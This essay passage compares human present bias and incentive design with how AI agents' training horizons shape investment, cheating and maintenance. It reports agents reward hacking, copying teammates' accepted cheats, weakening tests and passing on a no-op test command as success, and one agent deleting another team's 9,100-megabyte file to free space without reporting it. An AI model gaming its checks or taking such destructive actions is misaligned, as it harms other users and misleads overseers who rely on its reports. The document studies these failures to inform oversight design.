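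### A 2026 test with learned ratings

A person can't rate every action of a large system, so a developer would probably train a model to do it. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox. He first reran DeepMind's simpler version of the experiment, which uses a table instead of a neural network.

He then replaced the exact ratings with learned ones. He trained one simple model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to cheating. The rating was the first probability minus the second.

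None of the agents trained this way went back to cheating often, and the best one never cheated. But it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for DeepMind's agent with exact ratings.

The 88-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much learned approval reduces performance, because Heath's best agent had 1,536 training steps, while DeepMind's runs had about a million. Heath thinks his agent had not trained for long enough, and longer training might have improved its work, brought the cheating back, or both. Most of his settings also had only one run each.

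The absence of cheating is weak evidence too. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, and the learned ratings may have been too poor for it to learn any strategy. The test was also easier than real oversight in one way, because one of his models learned to predict cheating directly, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody knows what the cheating will look like.

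### Investments that the overseer doesn't recognize

Suppose an agent could spend 10 now on reorganizing a program and save 15 later. Under MONA, the agent learns to reorganize only if the overseer's rating exceeds 10. If she expects the work to save only 8, training discourages it, even if the agent could predict the full 15. With ordinary long-horizon training, the agent could learn the work's value by trying it and seeing the result.

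Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game how good it was. An overseer rating that move in advance would probably have marked it down, so MONA would have been unlikely to teach it. A surprising strategy that wins at Go is a good one, because the reward is for winning, which is exactly what the designer wants. In most office or programming work, a surprising strategy with a high score may be a real improvement or a trick.

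The designer can help the overseer recognize more investments. The overseer can take her time, because the ratings are needed only during training. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that she could even commission a research project to judge an action. The agent could also explain why an action is a good idea before she rates it. An explanation might have earned credit for the reorganized program, but allowing explanations also makes it easier for the agent to persuade her to approve a bad action.

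Another option is to lengthen the horizon a little. The agent then gets credit for the real rewards of the next few steps, and the overseer rates only what lies beyond them. This lets the agent be rewarded for an investment that produces results within those steps without relying on her judgement, but it does the same for a trick that works as quickly. When Farquhar and colleagues changed Camera Dropbox so that the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, they could use a longer horizon before the agent began to cheat. They recommend a cautious guess for real systems, because a developer won't know how many steps the shortest trick takes.

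A slightly longer horizon can be worse even when cheating is impossible. In a three-step example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91 because it gives up a good path for a reward at the second step and doesn't account for the large loss at the third. Without an overseer's rating of what comes after the horizon, an agent that looks further ahead can invest in the wrong thing.

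## Which human lessons carry over to AI?

Findings about measurement carry over best. AI agents neglect work that nobody rewards, as pupils and factory workers do, and some also cheat on the measure. Findings that depend on how people feel about waiting, such as the appeal of commitment devices and bundled pay, mostly don't carry over. Defaults and rewards for inputs can work for AI systems too, though for different reasons.

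### How AI myopia differs from present bias

A present-biased person breaks her own plans. In the 10-and-15 example, she plans to invest tomorrow, then refuses when tomorrow comes. An agent trained with a discount factor γ of 0 gives tomorrow no weight, so it has no far-sighted plan to break. Because it learned from human writing, a language model trained that way may still write that it will add the tests later and then not add them. That looks like procrastination, but it isn't evidence of a more patient preference that payments could help the model act on.

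A subsidy that gets a present-biased person to exercise helps her by the standard of her own earlier plans. A myopic AI system has no such plans, so a reward serves its designer's goals, as wages serve an employer's. A developer who sets the discount factor γ knows the system's horizon, but a company that rents someone else's model may not, so it has to infer the horizon from the model's behaviour, as economists do with people.

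Training rewards also differ from payments, which give a worker one more reason to act. A training reward adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, and the network keeps its new behaviour after the rewards stop.

Merely promising an AI agent a reward in its prompt may do nothing. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two language models on 60 tasks with checkable results. Wording the prompt as an incentive had no detectable effect on success, though an experiment of this size could have missed a small one. Su argues that an incentive works on an agent only if it changes what the agent can do or what it earns, so a budget the agent can't spend has no effect.

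Short-sightedness harms people, so policymakers try to offset it. But a developer may have given an AI system a short horizon on purpose, to prevent multi-step reward hacking, and a badly placed reward can undo that protection.

The table takes the main findings from the human experiments and sets out what each depends on.

| Finding in people | What it depends on | Agent trained with γ at 0 | Agent trained with a long horizon |
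|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding practice beat rewarding test scores for pupils | Pupils don't know how to improve their results | Holds for another reason: later results earn it no credit | Often fails, because training can discover what works |
| Rewarded work can displace unmeasured work | Tasks compete for time and attention | Holds | Holds |
| Extra effort fades after payments end | The payment leaves the person mostly unchanged | Fails | Fails |
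| Bundled pay costs less | People are more impatient over effort than over pay | Fails | Fails |
| People stay with the default | Opting out takes effort that people put off | Agents follow defaults, but not from procrastination | Same |
| Commitment devices help some people | People foresee their own lapses | Fails | Mostly fails, because steady discounting causes no lapses |

### Unmeasured work and exploited measures

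An AI agent doesn't get tired, but its tasks can still compete because developers limit how much computation it uses and how much text it can process at once. It may also have less reason than a person to do the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed salary assumes workers are somewhat willing to do that task anyway. The nearest equivalent in an AI system is behaviour it learned before the rewards began, such as the broad tests that DeepMind's short-horizon agent kept writing without any reward for breadth. Rewards can gradually remove that behaviour, as they did in the agent with ordinary training.

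Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent was measured on how much space it freed, not on how this affected the other team's work.

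The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. The estimates are rough enough that the order of the best models is uncertain (the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent), but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

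Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so training by reward doesn't have to produce a high rate. But even if only the 0.8 percent rate held outside the tests, an agent that handled 10,000 tasks a month would cheat on 80 of them. The tracker also doesn't separate agents by training horizon, and a short horizon doesn't prevent the many cheats that take a single step. A designer who rewards a myopic agent for maintenance therefore has to protect the measure of maintenance from cheating as carefully as any other designer.

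*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that reinforcement learning can lead a model to unintended solutions if developers design the training tasks badly.

Agents also copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

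Thirty-four percent still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, so a payer who finds a cheat also has to remove it from the records that other agents read.

### Rewarding practice or results

Pupils in New York wanted the money for higher scores but didn't seem to know how to earn it. Current coding agents usually know how to write tests and documentation, so lack of knowledge is a weaker reason to reward their inputs. But if an agent's discount factor γ is 0, a reward that arrives with the final result affects only its last action, so the designer has to reward each earlier action as the agent takes it.

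The designer then has to choose the right action to reward, as a teacher does. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) followed agents through sequences of tasks on the same code. When an agent's code passed the earlier tests, the researchers detected no extra difficulty for whoever worked on it next. None of the properties they measured in the code itself predicted when such code would hinder the next task. Most of the extra difficulty came from failing tests that earlier changes had left behind. Agents almost never repaired these failures, and the damage compounded.

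A designer who rewarded tidy-looking code would therefore have rewarded the wrong thing, as the Dallas programme may have done when it paid Spanish-speaking pupils to read English books. Rewarding an agent for keeping all earlier tests passing would address the larger problem. It would also suit a myopic agent, because a program can run the tests immediately after each change. The agent must not be able to edit the tests, or it could earn the reward by weakening them.

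With a long horizon, rewarding results lets the agent discover methods that the designer didn't know about, including tricks.

### Bundled pay and commitment devices

Bundling saves money when someone is more impatient over effort than over pay. A standard reinforcement-learning agent discounts effort and reward by the same γ, so the condition for a cheaper lump sum in the two-day example becomes γ < 2γ − 1. That requires a γ above 1, which the standard method doesn't allow, so bundling never reduces the reward such an agent needs. A designer has little reason to economize on reward anyway, because it is only a number. The designer's money goes to computation and the overseer's time.

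Bundling could also remove the protection of a short horizon. Suppose an agent loses 10 reward on each of two steps and gains 25 after the second. The first step is worth −10 + γ × (25 − 10), which is positive only if γ is above two thirds. A designer who raises γ that far for the bundle also makes it worthwhile for the agent to use any trick that loses 1 now and gains more than 1.5 at the next step. An easy test that makes the next task trivial could be such a trick.

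Neither a myopic AI system nor a far-sighted one with a constant discount factor (γ) has a reason to use a commitment device. Training with γ = 0 never rewards the myopic system for giving up anything today to secure a gain tomorrow, and the far-sighted system has no lapses of self-control to prevent.

A developer can still impose the restriction without the agent's agreement, for instance by blocking every change to a program until it passes the tests. This avoids the low take-up and inadequate penalties that weakened the savings and smoking contracts. Like those contracts, it reduces flexibility, because even changes that aren't worth testing have to be tested.

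### Do agents stick with defaults?

Workers often stay with a default savings rate because they keep putting off the form to change it. Coding agents also follow defaults, but because someone wrote them down. Many software projects contain a file of standing instructions for agents, and *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested what happens when one of those instructions is out of date.

The agents fixed the assigned bug in nearly every run. They almost always followed an outdated test command, and Sonnet copied it in full in 35 of 40 runs. The command tested nothing but could still be reported as a success. Agents followed an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs. They never followed an outdated note on where to find some code, but no task needed that note. The study covers only three cases, too few to show which kinds of instruction agents follow most.

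A good default can therefore get an agent to invest with very little setup, since one correct line may lead it to run tests on every task. But a bad default wastes effort just as reliably. Deleting the outdated line removed most of its effect, and correcting it removed all of it. The maintainer may not notice the error, because the agents usually recover and finish the job.

Software also resembles pensions in that someone else can make the investment. A developer can set the tests to run automatically after every change, so the agent doesn't have to choose to run them.

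### Effects that don't fade

Most of the extra gym visits that employers paid for disappeared within months, so employers would have to keep paying to maintain them. A trained model keeps its behaviour, so a developer needs to train it only once.

A model's mistakes also last. A farmer can stop buying useless fertilizer once the subsidy ends, but a model that learned to write useless documentation keeps writing it until someone retrains it. Training can also spread a bad habit beyond the task that rewarded it. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 tasks to test this and reports that a model that learns to cheat where little harm results also cheats where the stakes are high. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

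Exposure alone can have a similar effect. Vaid gave agents a new problem with no record of teammates' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

### Why do coding agents neglect maintenance?

As with people, short-sightedness is only one possible reason a coding agent leaves a program harder to maintain. The agent may also have no memory between tasks, too small a budget, the wrong information or no instruction to do the upkeep.

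The evidence on whether agents neglect maintenance is mixed. Technical debt is the extra work that quick programming creates later. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) reports that AI tools have reduced experienced developers' productivity by adding to this debt. The 2026 study of agents' changes found no detectable debt in code that passed the earlier tests. The findings may be compatible, because the 2025 paper studied people using AI tools, and the 2026 study also found a large burden where agents had broken something.

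Coding agents do some upkeep without much prompting. Refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does, is an investment in later work. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that 36.6 percent of agents' refactoring came in changes whose descriptions didn't mention it. Agents did slightly more small, local cleanup, such as improving names, than people did.

An agent that starts every task from scratch resembles the generations in Phelps and Pollak's 1968 model more than a person who procrastinates, because each run leaves its work to a successor. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) tested whether memory helps. Agents reused more of their own code when they were given a short list of the functions they had written earlier. When they were given the full text of that code instead, reuse was 29.2 percent, no better than when they were given nothing.

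The drawback of the list was that agents relied on it and explored less. They opened 13.5 files per turn, compared with 27.7 for agents without memory, and reused less of the code others had written for the project (50.5 percent against 58.9 percent).

Deciding what to remember is an investment. *CoReMem* (2026) proposes valuing a stored memory by the effort it saves on later tasks the agent hasn't seen, and criticizes an earlier method for measuring the gain on the task that produced the memory. Reward shaping similarly credits actions for their later benefits.

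In Su's experiment, the motivational prompts didn't help, but giving agents more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent. These agents evidently lacked resources, much as many Nairobi households lacked cash for a stove. But each run cost 4.8 times as much, so the extra spending would have bought more successes per dollar only if agents had succeeded less than 21 percent of the time without it (1 ÷ 4.8).

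In the study of outdated instructions, nobody asked the agents to update the file. They noticed other outdated parts, but their job was to fix a bug. The easiest test is to ask. A user can run the same agent many times and change one thing each time, which economists can't do with a person. The user can ask for the upkeep, then supply a short overview of the code, then raise the budget. If the agent still neglects maintenance, its training is the likelier cause. The training may have produced a short horizon, or its reward may never have covered maintenance, and a user can't tell which without knowing how the developer trained the agent.

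These experiments on coding agents tested existing models under different conditions and did not retrain them with a longer horizon. They show that memory, information and budget matter, but they don't show how much a longer horizon would add.

Many programmers do the long-term thinking themselves. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describes three practitioners who decide when and what to refactor. Two have their agents do the refactoring. The third, Hashimoto, did a small piece by hand because he expected it to improve later agent sessions. *Agentic Refactoring* similarly recommends that people identify the weak parts of a program and agents restructure them.

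### Overseers who are present-biased

If a short-horizon AI relies on people for foresight, their present bias can enter the system. Suppose a student asks an AI tutor for help. A finished answer is worth 8 to her now. A guided explanation is worth 1 now and 9 at the exam, for a total of 10. With β at 0.75, about the pooled estimate for rewards other than money, she values the explanation at 1 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.75, so she rates the finished answer higher. A developer who trains the tutor on such ratings teaches it to hand over answers. Training can turn this one preference into a consistent habit that also affects patient students.

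Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers currently train many chatbots this way. They use "alignment myopia" to mean relying on what users like in the moment and neglecting what helps them later. The harms they fear include weaker skills, fewer human relationships and dependence on the chatbot for comfort. One study they cite followed cancer specialists for a year and found that early gains in productivity from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Their article reviews other research and reports no new experiment, and they acknowledge that training is only one of several causes.

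DeepMind's MONA method also trains on immediate ratings, but its overseer rates an action by its expected later value. The harm that Denton and colleagues describe comes from short-sighted ratings, and a longer horizon wouldn't necessarily correct those ratings. They discuss recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos for users. Platforms moved from rewarding clicks to rewarding long-term value, but they mostly measured that value by whether users kept coming back, and rewarding this can worsen addiction. A system with a long horizon that is trained on this measure is rewarded for making people dependent.

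Denton and colleagues want training to use evidence of how interactions affect people over days, months and years. Such evidence is slow to collect and hard to trace to anything specific the chatbot did. Training on it would also lengthen the chatbot's horizon, so the measure of these effects would have to be very good.

Developers could also keep the ratings immediate but collect them when people are patient. The Berkeley participants assigned themselves more work when they chose a week ahead. Similarly, a tutor's developer could ask students before term whether they want answers or explanations. At that distance β reduces the value of both options by the same factor, to 6 for the answer and 7.5 for the explanation, so the student picks the explanation. This also eases the worry about paternalism that Denton and colleagues raise, because the student sets the standard. Asking early wouldn't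 help students who don't realize that explanations teach them more.

The same reasoning applies to an overseer who rates an agent's work on a program. A manager waiting for a new feature feels the delay from thorough testing now and the benefit later, so she may discourage testing that is worth the delay. An overseer who rates examples during training isn't waiting to use the results, so present bias should distort her ratings less than those of users in the middle of a task.

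### Models that imitate human impatience

A language model may also sound impatient because it learned from text by impatient people. Asked to choose between $40 today and $50 next month, it may take the $40, as many people would. That answer doesn't reveal the discount factor γ used in its training. A model trained with a long horizon could imitate an impatient person, and a model trained with γ = 0 could give a patient answer and still never learn to write tests whose reward comes later.

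Such answers are also unstable. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave four openly available models six behaviour tests, including a set of multiple-choice questions on "myopic reward". They asked a model each question ten times, and between 23 and 88 percent of questions produced more than one outcome, depending on the model and the test. In a test of whether a model would refuse a request, the model complied 70 percent of the time when its reasoning opened with "Okay, so I need to" and 40 percent of the time when it opened with "Alright, so I need to".

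A tester who asks an agent the same question twice might mistake random variation in its answers for a broken plan. Present bias makes people less willing to make an effort as the time for it approaches, whereas random variation goes both ways. A fair test would repeat each question many times, both for choices that start now and for choices between two later dates. Instead of asking about money, a tester could give the agent tasks where effort at one step brings a benefit several steps later.

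Imitated impatience also needs a different remedy. Kortukov and colleagues trained a simple predictor to estimate, from a model's internal activity, how it will eventually behave. The model drafts several versions of its next sentence, and their method keeps the one most likely, according to the predictor, to lead to the behaviour the user wants, with almost no loss of quality. The method works on a finished model, so it doesn't alter the training horizon. A developer who mistook an impatient answer for a sign of myopic training might lengthen the horizon instead, which would give up the protection against multi-step tricks and might not make the answers more patient.
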